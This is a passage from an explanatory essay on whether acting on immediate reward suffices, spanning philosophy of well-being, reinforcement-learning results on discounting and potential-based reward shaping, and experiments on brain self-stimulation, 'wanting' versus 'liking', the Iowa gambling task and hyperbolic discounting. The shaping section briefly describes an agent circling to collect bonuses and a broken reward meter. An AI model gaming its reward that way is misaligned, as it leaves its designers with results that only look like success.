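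Pleasure remains a possible standard despite the paradox. Sidgwick concludes that the pursuit of pleasure is "self-limiting", meaning that a sensible hedonist should sometimes put that aim out of mind. He thinks this is easy enough in practice, because attention can alternate between an activity and its rewards, and people often forget their original aims without trying.

Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, develops this into a general reply. He separates the standard for judging a life from the way a person should think while living it. His "sophisticated hedonist" wants to lead the happiest life available but does not try to choose each action for the sake of happiness. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game, but who wins more often once absorbed in playing. The hedonist can love a friend for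 the friend's own sake but would reconsider the friendship if it made life miserable. The same structure suits a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results for everyone. *The Alienation Objection* describes Railton's sophisticated consequentialist as committed to a life with the best results but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist.

A critic may say that a commitment someone would drop for the sake of happiness was never a commitment to the friend. Railton answers that this standard is too strict, since parents can care about both of their children for their own sakes even though they might one day have to put one child's needs before the other's. *Morality and Alienation*, a critique of Railton, argues instead that people cannot choose their intentions at will, and that giving up the search for happiness in order to be happy requires a contradictory will. This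 would be a serious problem if a person had to seek happiness and give up the search at the same time, but Sidgwick had already described how someone can do them in turn. A man who is bored with life takes up scientific work just to keep busy, finds it irksome at first, and comes to care about the results without ever having to decide to stop wanting happiness.

Railton does not say how often such people should step back and check. They may spend years in a career that makes them unhappy if they check rarely, but checking every evening brings back the self-consciousness they were trying to avoid. The right interval will differ from one activity to another, and no general argument establishes what it is.

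### What a person would want if fully informed

So far, reflection has helped people get more of a good they have already identified. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person's good is what they would want after enough information and reflection. Sidgwick stated an early version of this view. He writes that people want champagne that will make them ill because they foresee the illness but don't feel it in advance. So he considers defining a person's good as what they would want if they foresaw all the consequences and fully imagined them.

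Sidgwick then notices a problem with using regret as the test. Some ways of living change people's desires so that they come to prefer a lesser good, and they may die content without ever regretting it. He therefore redefines a person's good as what they would want now, before the change, if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined every course open to them. He accepts this definition as intelligible, but he thinks common sense also gives the desire for one's own good authority over other desires, which a description of what someone would want does not include.

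In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described "cognitive psychotherapy", a process that could in principle take place. A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, without pressure or praise from anyone else. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Suppose a man fears all dogs because one bit him when he was a child. If he keeps thinking about how rarely dogs bite, the fear should fade, so Brandt would class it as irrational. Brandt relied here on psychologists' findings about how conditioned responses weaken.

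Picturing facts vividly can also distort a desire. Allan Gibbard objected that someone who vividly pictured other people's digestion might no longer be able to bear eating in company. The facts pictured are true, yet few would conclude that the wish to dine with friends had been irrational. Brandt could answer that these facts are not relevant to dinner, but he would then need an account of relevance. He could not simply define relevant facts as those that change desires, because these facts do change them.

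Railton replaces therapy with advice from a better-informed self. In "Moral Realism" (1986, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003), he describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has Lonnie's psychology together with complete information and unlimited powers of imagination. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to take his place, which in this case is clear fluids. The account relies on what the informed self wants for the ordinary one because their needs differ. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, but would want a lost version of themselves to have one.

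Railton does not think people have to work this out to benefit. If Lonnie happens to drink a clear liquid and feels better, he will tend to want it again. His desires then move towards his good by trial and error, provided the relief comes soon enough for him to connect it with the drink.

### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), questions whether anyone could have the information that these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside, and descriptions may not be enough. But if the adviser lives through each life in turn, the earlier lives will change how the later ones feel. Sobel's example is life in a closed religious community like that of the Amish, which may feel as it does partly because the person knows little about the alternatives. An adviser who remembers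 city life cannot have that experience.

The adviser might forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts that this would help. The memories would come from people with different tastes, and the adviser would have to judge them from whatever state of mind he or she ended up in. Recalling the lives in a different order might produce a different ranking, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

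Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), adds that the adviser must have some character, which affects how a person responds to facts. A sceptical adviser will have trouble appreciating a life of religious devotion. If the theorist makes the adviser more receptive, the adviser is no longer much like the person being advised, who can reasonably ask why a stranger's wishes should settle what is good for them. Sobel takes the worry further, suggesting that a being with perfect knowledge might see an ordinary human life as people see severe brain damage, and might think the person living it would be better off dead.

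Defenders can make the theory less ambitious. Nobody has to live through every possible life to settle Lonnie's choice between milk and water, and most choices are more like his than like a choice between the convent and the stock exchange. For the larger choices, defenders can accept that some pairs of lives have no ranking. This would not be strange, since people who have lived in two very different ways often cannot say which was better, though critics see it as an admission of defeat.

 

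On the question of authority, Railton can reply that Lonnie-Plus starts from Lonnie's own psychology and is choosing for someone whose place he is about to take. In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), Rosati later proposed that the imagined circumstances count only if the actual person, thinking calmly under ordinary conditions, would care about what they would want in those circumstances. This ties the advice to the person who receives it, but it also means that they judge corrections from their present outlook, which may itself need correcting.

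David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), asks why information should matter on these theories. People check the time in good light because there is a correct time and good light helps them read it. If nothing is good independently of what people want, there seems to be no correct answer for better information to help them find. Sobel, who has since defended theories that base a person's good on desire, answers that people want things for what they are actually like. Someone who orders a dish wants the taste it will have, so information about the taste helps them want what they were after all along. This answer supports correcting people's factual mistakes more than it supports replacing their tastes.

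### Questions of fact

Argument can show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. Even if pleasure is the good, for instance, it does not follow that people should keep their minds on pleasure. But someone who accepts Sidgwick's principle of equal concern for all times can still misjudge how tomorrow will feel, and so put the wrong numbers into Bentham's calculation of pleasures and pains.

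Whether thinking improves those numbers depends on how well people predict their own feelings and whether pausing weakens or strengthens a craving. Sidgwick treated the choice between impulse and calculation as a question for experience to settle. He allowed that instinct may be the safer guide in some cases, but thought that when the two clearly conflict, people who look back seldom conclude that the impulse was right. He cited only common sense and common experience for this, and psychologists have since run experiments in which people who reflected chose worse.

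## Mathematical results on when immediate reward is enough

Mathematicians can answer part of the question without experiments, because if the reward measures exactly what the designer wants, a short-sighted agent's success depends only on how its actions affect later states and rewards. They usually assume a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

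### When actions do not change later states

The easiest case is the contextual bandit, in which the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. For example, a news site might show each visitor one of two headlines and get a reward of 1 for a click. If the headline doesn't affect who visits next or what they will want to read, the site does best by showing each visitor the headline they are more likely to click.

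To see why, split the value of an action into two parts. The return from taking action a in state s, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

In a contextual bandit, the discounted future reward is the same for every action, so the action with the highest immediate reward has the highest return, whatever γ is.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) describes how far a problem is from this case using two numbers from *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016). The first, action variation, measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next states. It is 0 in a contextual bandit and reaches its maximum of 2 when two actions lead to entirely different states, as in the example of one now or three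 later. The second, value-function variation, is the largest difference in value between any two states.

The upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose by using a short horizon has the product of these two numbers as a factor, so the agent loses nothing if either is 0. For an agent with γ = 0, the second number is 0 when every state offers the same best immediate reward. The agent then gets the highest possible reward at every step, wherever it ends up, so planning could not improve on that.

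Lefebvre and Durand consider the bandit model justified for recommender systems when current recommendations do not affect the outcome of future ones. This condition is hard to meet because a recommended video can change what the viewer wants to watch next. They also observe that people who build real systems tend to choose the bandit model because they have little data, which is not evidence that the condition holds.

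### Putting later consequences into the next reward

When actions do affect later states, a designer can add an immediate bonus for reaching a promising state. But a poorly designed bonus can backfire. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for every move towards a goal may go round in circles to keep collecting it, as a simulated cyclist once did.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

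γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In potential-based shaping with γ = 1, an agent that returns to where it started has gained and lost the same amount of potential, so its bonuses add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

The proof for other values of γ is short. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

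The two γΦ(s₁) terms have opposite signs and cancel, and so do the later pairs. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policies remain the best.

According to the slides, this form is also necessary, so no other kind of bonus comes with the same guarantee for every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extends the result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

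The guarantee holds for any potential, but one choice also makes foresight unnecessary. Let Φ be the optimal value function V*, which gives the best return available from each state. The next shaped reward is then

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

The first two terms add up to the best return the agent can get if it takes this action, and the last term is the best return it can get from s by any action. The difference is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. If chance affects the next state, this is true on average. An agent with γ = 0, which maximises only its next shaped reward, therefore acts optimally. Barto's agent, which looks one step ahead with correct values, does the same calculation itself, whereas shaping builds it into the reward.

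In the example of one now or three later, with γ = 0.9, the state after B is worth 3 and the state after A is worth 0. The starting state is worth 2.7, since the best plan is to take B and receive 3 one step later. The shaped rewards are:

A: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2.7 = −1.7

B: 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0

The agent with γ = 0 now chooses B, and would do so even with a fairly poor estimate of what follows. If x is the potential of the state after B, the agent prefers B whenever 0.9x is greater than 1, which means x must be above about 1.11. The potential of the starting state makes no difference, because the designer subtracts it from the rewards of both actions.

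| Potential of the state after B | Next shaped reward for A | Next shaped reward for B | Choice with γ = 0 | Choice with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | −1.7 | 0 | B | B |
| 2 | −1.7 | −0.9 | B | B |
| 1 | −1.7 | −1.8 | A | B |

In the last row, the potential is too low, and only the short-sighted agent makes a mistake. The agent with γ = 0.9 gets a smaller bonus for B at first but a correspondingly larger shaped reward at the next step, where the designer subtracts only 1 from the 3. The short-sighted agent ignores that step. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee therefore protects a far-sighted agent from a bad potential, but an agent with γ = 0 depends on the potential being good enough. The same is true when an overseer's approval serves as the potential.

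Estimates that are too high can also mislead the short-sighted agent, though not in this example, where B is the right choice anyway. If B led to a later reward of only 0.5, A would be better. But if the designer mistakenly estimated the value of the state after B as 2, B would get a discounted bonus of 1.8, and the agent would wrongly choose B.

However, anyone who knows V* has already solved the problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) proposes using the agent's current estimate of the values as the potential and updating it as the agent learns. It includes a proof that the method converges when the agent stores a separate value for each state. The method can give an agent more frequent feedback when rewards are rare. But the early bonuses are only as good as the agent's early estimates, so an agent with γ = 0 could not safely rely on them.

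### What a wrong estimate can cost

In the example, the estimate for the state after B can be 1.89 too low before the choice changes. Other problems are less forgiving, and in a long task the agent can make the same mistake repeatedly. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove a limit on the total damage, slightly tightening an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. If no state's estimated value is off by more than ε, an agent that always takes the action that looks best one step ahead loses at most

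2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with an optimal agent.

The agent picks a worse action only if it looks at least as good as the best one. At worst, the estimate for the state after the worse action is ε too high and the estimate for the state after the best action is ε too low. After discounting, the true value of the chosen action can therefore be at most 2γε below that of the best one. If L is the largest loss from any starting state, then L is at most 2γε for the present mistake plus γL for everything that follows. Rearranging gives the limit, L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

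With ε = 0.1, the agent can lose at most 0.2 when γ = 0.5, 1.8 when γ = 0.9 and 19.8 when γ = 0.99. Small errors in the values therefore matter much more in tasks with a long horizon. The limit is a worst case, and the actual loss is often far smaller. In the example, an error of 1.89 gives a limit of about 34, but the agent that wrongly takes A loses only 1.7.

Singh and Yee also allow for errors in the reward. If each reward may be off by up to α, the limit becomes 2(γε + α)/(1 − γ). A reward error of 0.1 then adds 2 to the limit when γ = 0.9 and 20 when γ = 0.99.

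A designer who doesn't know the optimal values can't calculate ε directly, but can bound it by recomputing each state's value from one step ahead and finding the largest change. If that change is 0.01 and γ = 0.9, then ε is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1. This check is useful only if the agent's estimates are already good, and Singh and Yee stress that they had few guarantees of that when the agent has to approximate the values instead of storing one for each state.

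An agent can also lose very little return and still fail completely at its task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, and the best policy takes about fifty steps to get there. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of that reward at the start is only about 0.005. An agent that never reaches the goal loses almost nothing by this measure, although it has failed at the one thing its designer wanted. Singh and Yee recommend choosing rewards and discount factors with this danger in mind.

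### Estimating values by acting at random

An agent may not need accurate values if crude ones rank the actions correctly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested nearly the crudest values available. For each action, they calculated the average return from taking it once and then acting at random until the end of the episode. They then asked whether always taking the action with the highest average would be optimal.

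They tested this in 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark of generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. None involved chance, so a program could list every state and calculate the exact answer. Some had tens of millions of states.

Choosing by the random averages was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. The researchers also ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

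Estimating values by random play works surprisingly well because it often ranks the actions correctly even when the estimates are badly wrong. In the example of one now or three later, with γ = 1, suppose the state after B offers two actions, one worth 3 and one worth nothing. The state's estimated value is then 1.5, half its true value but still more than the 1 from A, so the agent correctly takes B. If the state instead offers four actions, one worth 3 and three worth nothing, the estimate is 0.75 and the agent wrongly takes A. Searching one step deeper before playing at random would fix this, because the agent would find the action worth 3.

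Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure called the effective horizon. An agent first tries every sequence of k actions and then plays m random continuations from each to estimate its value. If A is the number of actions available at each step, the effective horizon is the smallest possible value of

k + log_A(m)

that gives the agent at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The number of steps the agent needs for learning grows exponentially with the effective horizon, not with the full length of the task. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and another common algorithm, DQN, each solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, although the worst case for a task of that size is about 10²⁵.

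Delaying the reward does not necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. If an agent earns 1 point for each correct action but receives all the points at the end, the random continuations still reach the end, so their total reward includes those points. A task is difficult when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward. Random play almost never finds that sequence, so the effective horizon is about as long as the task.

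This result therefore offers little support for following immediate reward alone. The agent chooses greedily, but it uses returns that run to the end of the episode, and someone has to play out the episode to obtain them. The environments also involved no chance, and the measure leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues also created 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds to see whether the effective horizon could predict how much shaping speeds up learning. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon's correlations with learning time across the original environments were higher, at 0.81 and 0.74, so it seems a better guide to which tasks are hard than to how much shaping will help.

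### Planning one step at a time

Another way to get by with little planning is to start with values that are too high and let experience lower them. In *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies*, Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2019) measured the regret of agents that do this. Regret is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with one that acts optimally from the beginning.

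The method starts each state at the highest value it could have. At every step, the agent adds the immediate reward of each action to the estimated value of the next state and takes the action with the highest total. It then updates the value of the state it is in.

In the example, with γ = 1 and a largest possible reward of 3, the agent starts by valuing the states after A and B at 3 each. It estimates A at 1 + 3 = 4 and B at 0 + 3 = 3, so it takes A. It finds that no further reward follows and lowers the value of that state to 0. On the next attempt, it estimates A at 1 and B at 3 and switches to B, having corrected its mistake by acting on it, without planning two steps ahead.

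If the agent knows how the environment works, its expected regret is at most SH² however many episodes it plays, where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and rewards are between 0 and 1. If the agent has to learn a model of the environment, its regret grows with experience, but Efroni and colleagues proved that it grows no faster than that of comparable agents that work out a complete plan before each episode (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors). One-step planning also reduces computation by a factor of S.

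The agent still needs a model and a table of values. It also takes later rewards into account gradually over many visits, with each update passing information about them back one step.

The proof also concerns total reward over many episodes, so early mistakes are acceptable if they become rare. This standard is reasonable in a game the agent can restart, but less so when a single bad action does permanent damage.

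### Shorter horizons when the model is inaccurate

In the results above, a short horizon at best matches a long one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a short horizon can do better when the agent plans with a model estimated from limited data. The paper separates the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses for planning, γ.

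With a larger γ, more policies could be the best one, depending on what the model predicts. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 possible policies. With γ = 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state, so only one policy can be best (if there are no ties), however wrong the model's predictions are. With γ close to 1, at least 256 policies could be best, depending on the model. An agent with few observations may then overfit by choosing a policy that fits chance patterns in its data. A smaller γ limits this overfitting.

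Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss that has two parts. The first is

R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)],

where R_max is the largest possible reward. It represents the cost of ignoring later consequences and falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second part represents the cost of trusting an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data. Together they suggest that some intermediate horizon is best and that the best horizon gets longer with more data.

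The formula is too loose for a designer to use in choosing a horizon. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first part alone is 90 times the largest reward, and no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each environment, they gave agents between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour and tested planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best γ was on average well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased.

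The same pattern appeared in a larger problem, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. The agent earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and testing the plan on a model built from the rest. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data, while no single fixed value did well for all amounts. They warn that a small test set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is, because a model built from few observations contains too little randomness.

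These experiments concern errors about what will happen, which shrink as the agent gathers data. More data would not correct a false reward. In the earlier example, more observations of the broken meter would only make the agent more certain that B leads to a reading of 3. If a designer lengthened the horizon as data accumulated, as these results recommend, the agent would eventually choose B.

Lefebvre and Durand extend the argument to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. They generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. For each version, they looked for the value of γ above which raising it further no longer changes the best policy. This value tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states, and it reached 0 when all the states looked alike. The result partly reflects their assumption that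 an agent who sees a merged state considers all the states behind it equally likely, whatever it did before, which leaves out some of the ways earlier actions matter.

They also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. The largest, which gives the longest horizon, worked best with accurate readings. With slightly noisy readings, a shorter horizon could beat a longer one. With very noisy readings, the agents failed at every horizon, so shortening it did not help.

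### When the best reward differs from the goal

A designer can also help a limited agent by giving it a reward that differs from what the designer wants. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) define an optimal reward as the one that leads a particular agent, in a particular range of environments, to do best by a separate measure of success, which they call fitness because they have evolution in mind.

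In one experiment, a simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Water earns no fitness, but the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, letting the animal learn over a lifetime of 75,000 steps with each one.

The best reward penalised thirst. A hungry animal received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. This beat every reward based on hunger alone, although hunger alone determined fitness. An extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst worked best. With some larger penalties, the animal was thirsty less of the time but spent too much time drinking to eat often enough.

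In a second experiment, boxes held food that escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, which was half the animal's life. The best reward still favoured opening boxes during that time. This had no apparent benefit while the boxes were empty, but it meant the animal already knew how to get food when it appeared.

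These animals had difficulty because they had to learn from scratch within one lifetime, not because of a short horizon, since they used γ = 0.99. A reward for drinking helped them learn sooner what eating depended on. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, treats the design of such rewards as a separate optimisation problem that arises because agents are limited in their ability to achieve their goals.

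A gap between the reward and the designer's goal can therefore be useful. But Singh and colleagues could find the useful gaps only because they had a correct measure of fitness and could run thousands of lifetimes to see which rewards increased it. The search also fitted the reward to one kind of world. If the animal could eat while thirsty, the same penalty would make it go and drink unnecessarily.

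## Experiments with animals and people

Singh, Lewis and Barto could give their simulated animals any reward they liked. Real animals already have brain systems that make food, water and mates attractive. Experimenters can switch these systems on when nothing useful is present, which gives the animal a strong immediate signal but no benefit.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain, after an electrode missed its target at McGill University in the early 1950s. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints his account. Olds gave the rat a mild electric shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept coming back to that corner. After 24 hours without food, the rat was put on a T-shaped platform with food in both arms, and Olds stimulated its brain halfway down the right arm.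 The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, so it never reached the food.

In 1954, Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The current was on for three hours and then off for half an hour. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, they counted how many 30-second intervals contained at least one press. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, gives the results for all 15 rats. Four had electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, and they pressed in 75–92% of intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off. A rat with its electrode in the mammillothalamic tract, a bundle of fibres deeper in the brain, pressed in 71% with the current on and 9% with it off. Stimulation at several other sites had little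 effect, and rats seemed to avoid it at two. The experiment showed convincingly that rats would press a lever for brain stimulation, but most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so it was a poor guide to which parts of the brain produce the effect.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported stronger effects in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again. Rats also crossed a floor that shocked their feet for the stimulation, and they tolerated more pain for it than rats that had not eaten for a day would for food.

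Olds wondered whether the rats were just stuck in a repetitive movement, so he had some of them run a maze to reach the lever. Their average time on the first run of each day, before any stimulation, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. They had learned where the lever was and sought it out. The attraction had limits at some electrode sites. One rat with a septal electrode pressed the lever about 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about as many times in total when it had access all day.

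The effect Olds found in rats also appears in other species and with other equipment. Bursten and Delgado (1958), in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*, reported it in monkeys. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, used a laser to activate only the cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Mice learned to press for the laser and, unlike mice pressing for food, did not slow down as they got more of it. But animals differ in what they will endure for stimulation. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, every third stimulation came with a foot shock, and some mice soon cut back while others continued.

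For a hungry rat, the stimulation resembles the broken meter in the example of one now or three later, because it gives a high reading without providing any food. Better planning would not have helped, since the rats already planned their way through the maze quite well to reach the lever.

### Wanting without liking

Olds measured how hard rats would work for stimulation, not how much they enjoyed it. In the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how they came to reject this view after once holding it. They distinguish "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward, from "liking", its immediate reaction of pleasure to receiving the reward. The quotation marks show that neither has to be conscious.

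To measure "liking", researchers put a liquid directly into a rat's mouth and watch its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. The amount a rat eats would be a worse measure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that a rat has to approach food before it can eat, so its intake also depends on "wanting".

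Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally at a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also give normal ratings to the taste of sugar and milkshakes. In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often.

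Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made rats seek out a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated certain cells in its amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward. Over three days, untreated rats averaged 1.75 shocks a session and learned to stay away. Rats whose laser activated cells with one type of dopamine receptor averaged 14.5, and they climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. Their average fell to 2.1 when the researchers turned the laser off and rose to 11.5 when they turned it back on.

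The rats may have accepted the shocks because the laser felt good. To check, Nguyen and Berridge let them work for the laser alone. Some never did, yet they had touched the rod almost as often as the others (13.8 times a session against 17.1). This counts against the explanation, but only four rats with that type of stimulation were in the group that never worked for the laser, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Earlier, in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) paired similar stimulation with sugar for some rats and cocaine for others. Each group pursued only the reward that came with the laser, which also suggests that the laser changes how attractive that reward is.

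Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, questions whether the brain sharply separates wanting a reward from liking it, and calls the dissociation "apparent". In his theory, the same specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels on receiving it, which is an efficient arrangement for evolution to produce. He does accept that dopamine controls a learned attraction to rewards and that this contributes to addiction.

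If Robinson and Berridge are right, Locke's drunkard may crave wine that he does not expect to enjoy. Socrates' comparison of near pleasures with near objects would not explain such a craving, and even a hedonist would have a reason to distrust it.

### Four decks of cards

In the Iowa gambling task, players who choose by immediate gains choose wrongly. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced the task in 1994. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss.

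| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tended to start with decks A and B and move to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, kept returning to A and B. Such patients often do normally on intelligence tests but make ruinous decisions about money and family.

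In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then measured how much players sweated and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they understood. Before the ten healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat more just before reaching for one. Three of these players never worked out what was wrong but still chose well. The six patients did not sweat more beforehand, and three of them chose badly even after they could explain which decks were bad.

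Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily feelings learned from past outcomes help steer choices. On this view, a feeling acts as a value function. The player feels uneasy about deck A before turning the card, and that unease reflects the losses that tend to follow.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The Iowa researchers had asked open questions about what players knew and felt. Maia and McClelland asked 20 players the same questions and asked another 20 to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average wins and losses (*Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*). Players in the second group could usually identify the good decks by the time they began choosing well, and they reported the best strategy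 more reliably than they followed it.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that this study had included no patients and had not measured sweating. The study therefore leaves open whether a bodily signal came before the players' knowledge. But the players knew enough to choose well without such a signal, which removes the main reason for thinking that it must have guided their choices. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* gives defenders of the hypothesis another reply by pointing out that critics seem to assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning, though Damasio's theory requires neither.

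The patients may have had trouble unlearning a preference, more than trouble caring about the future. The losses in decks A and B do not start with the first card, so players first learn to like these decks and then have to change their minds. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

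Healthy people perform less consistently on the Iowa Gambling Task than the original results suggested, and many keep choosing deck B, where losses are large but rare. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* addresses this problem. The problem matters because the evidence for somatic markers comes largely from this one task, as Dunn and Lawrence note in a critical review.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

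Delay alone can also change a choice. In 1987, the psychologist James Mazur found that a simple formula described how pigeons value delayed food:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the value now, A is the amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the animal discounts. The curve is a hyperbola, so the pattern is called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone with k = 0.5 a day can have 50 on a given date or 100 five days later.

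| Delay before the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 28.6 |
| 3 days | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 days | 8.3 | 11.8 |

Ten days ahead, this person prefers to wait for the 100. Once the 50 is less than three days away, they switch to the 50, although neither reward has changed. An agent with an ordinary discount factor never switches. It multiplies the 100 by γ⁵ for the extra five days, whether they start today or next month, so it always waits if γ = 0.9 and never waits if γ = 0.8.

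Pigeons reverse their preferences as the formula predicts. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) offered five pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain at once and four seconds after a short wait. The pigeons nearly always took the smaller amount, but they tended to choose the larger one when they had to commit well in advance. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, George Ainslie (1974) gave ten pigeons a key that removed the temptation before it appeared. Three learned to use this form of correction, which requires no willpower at the critical moment.

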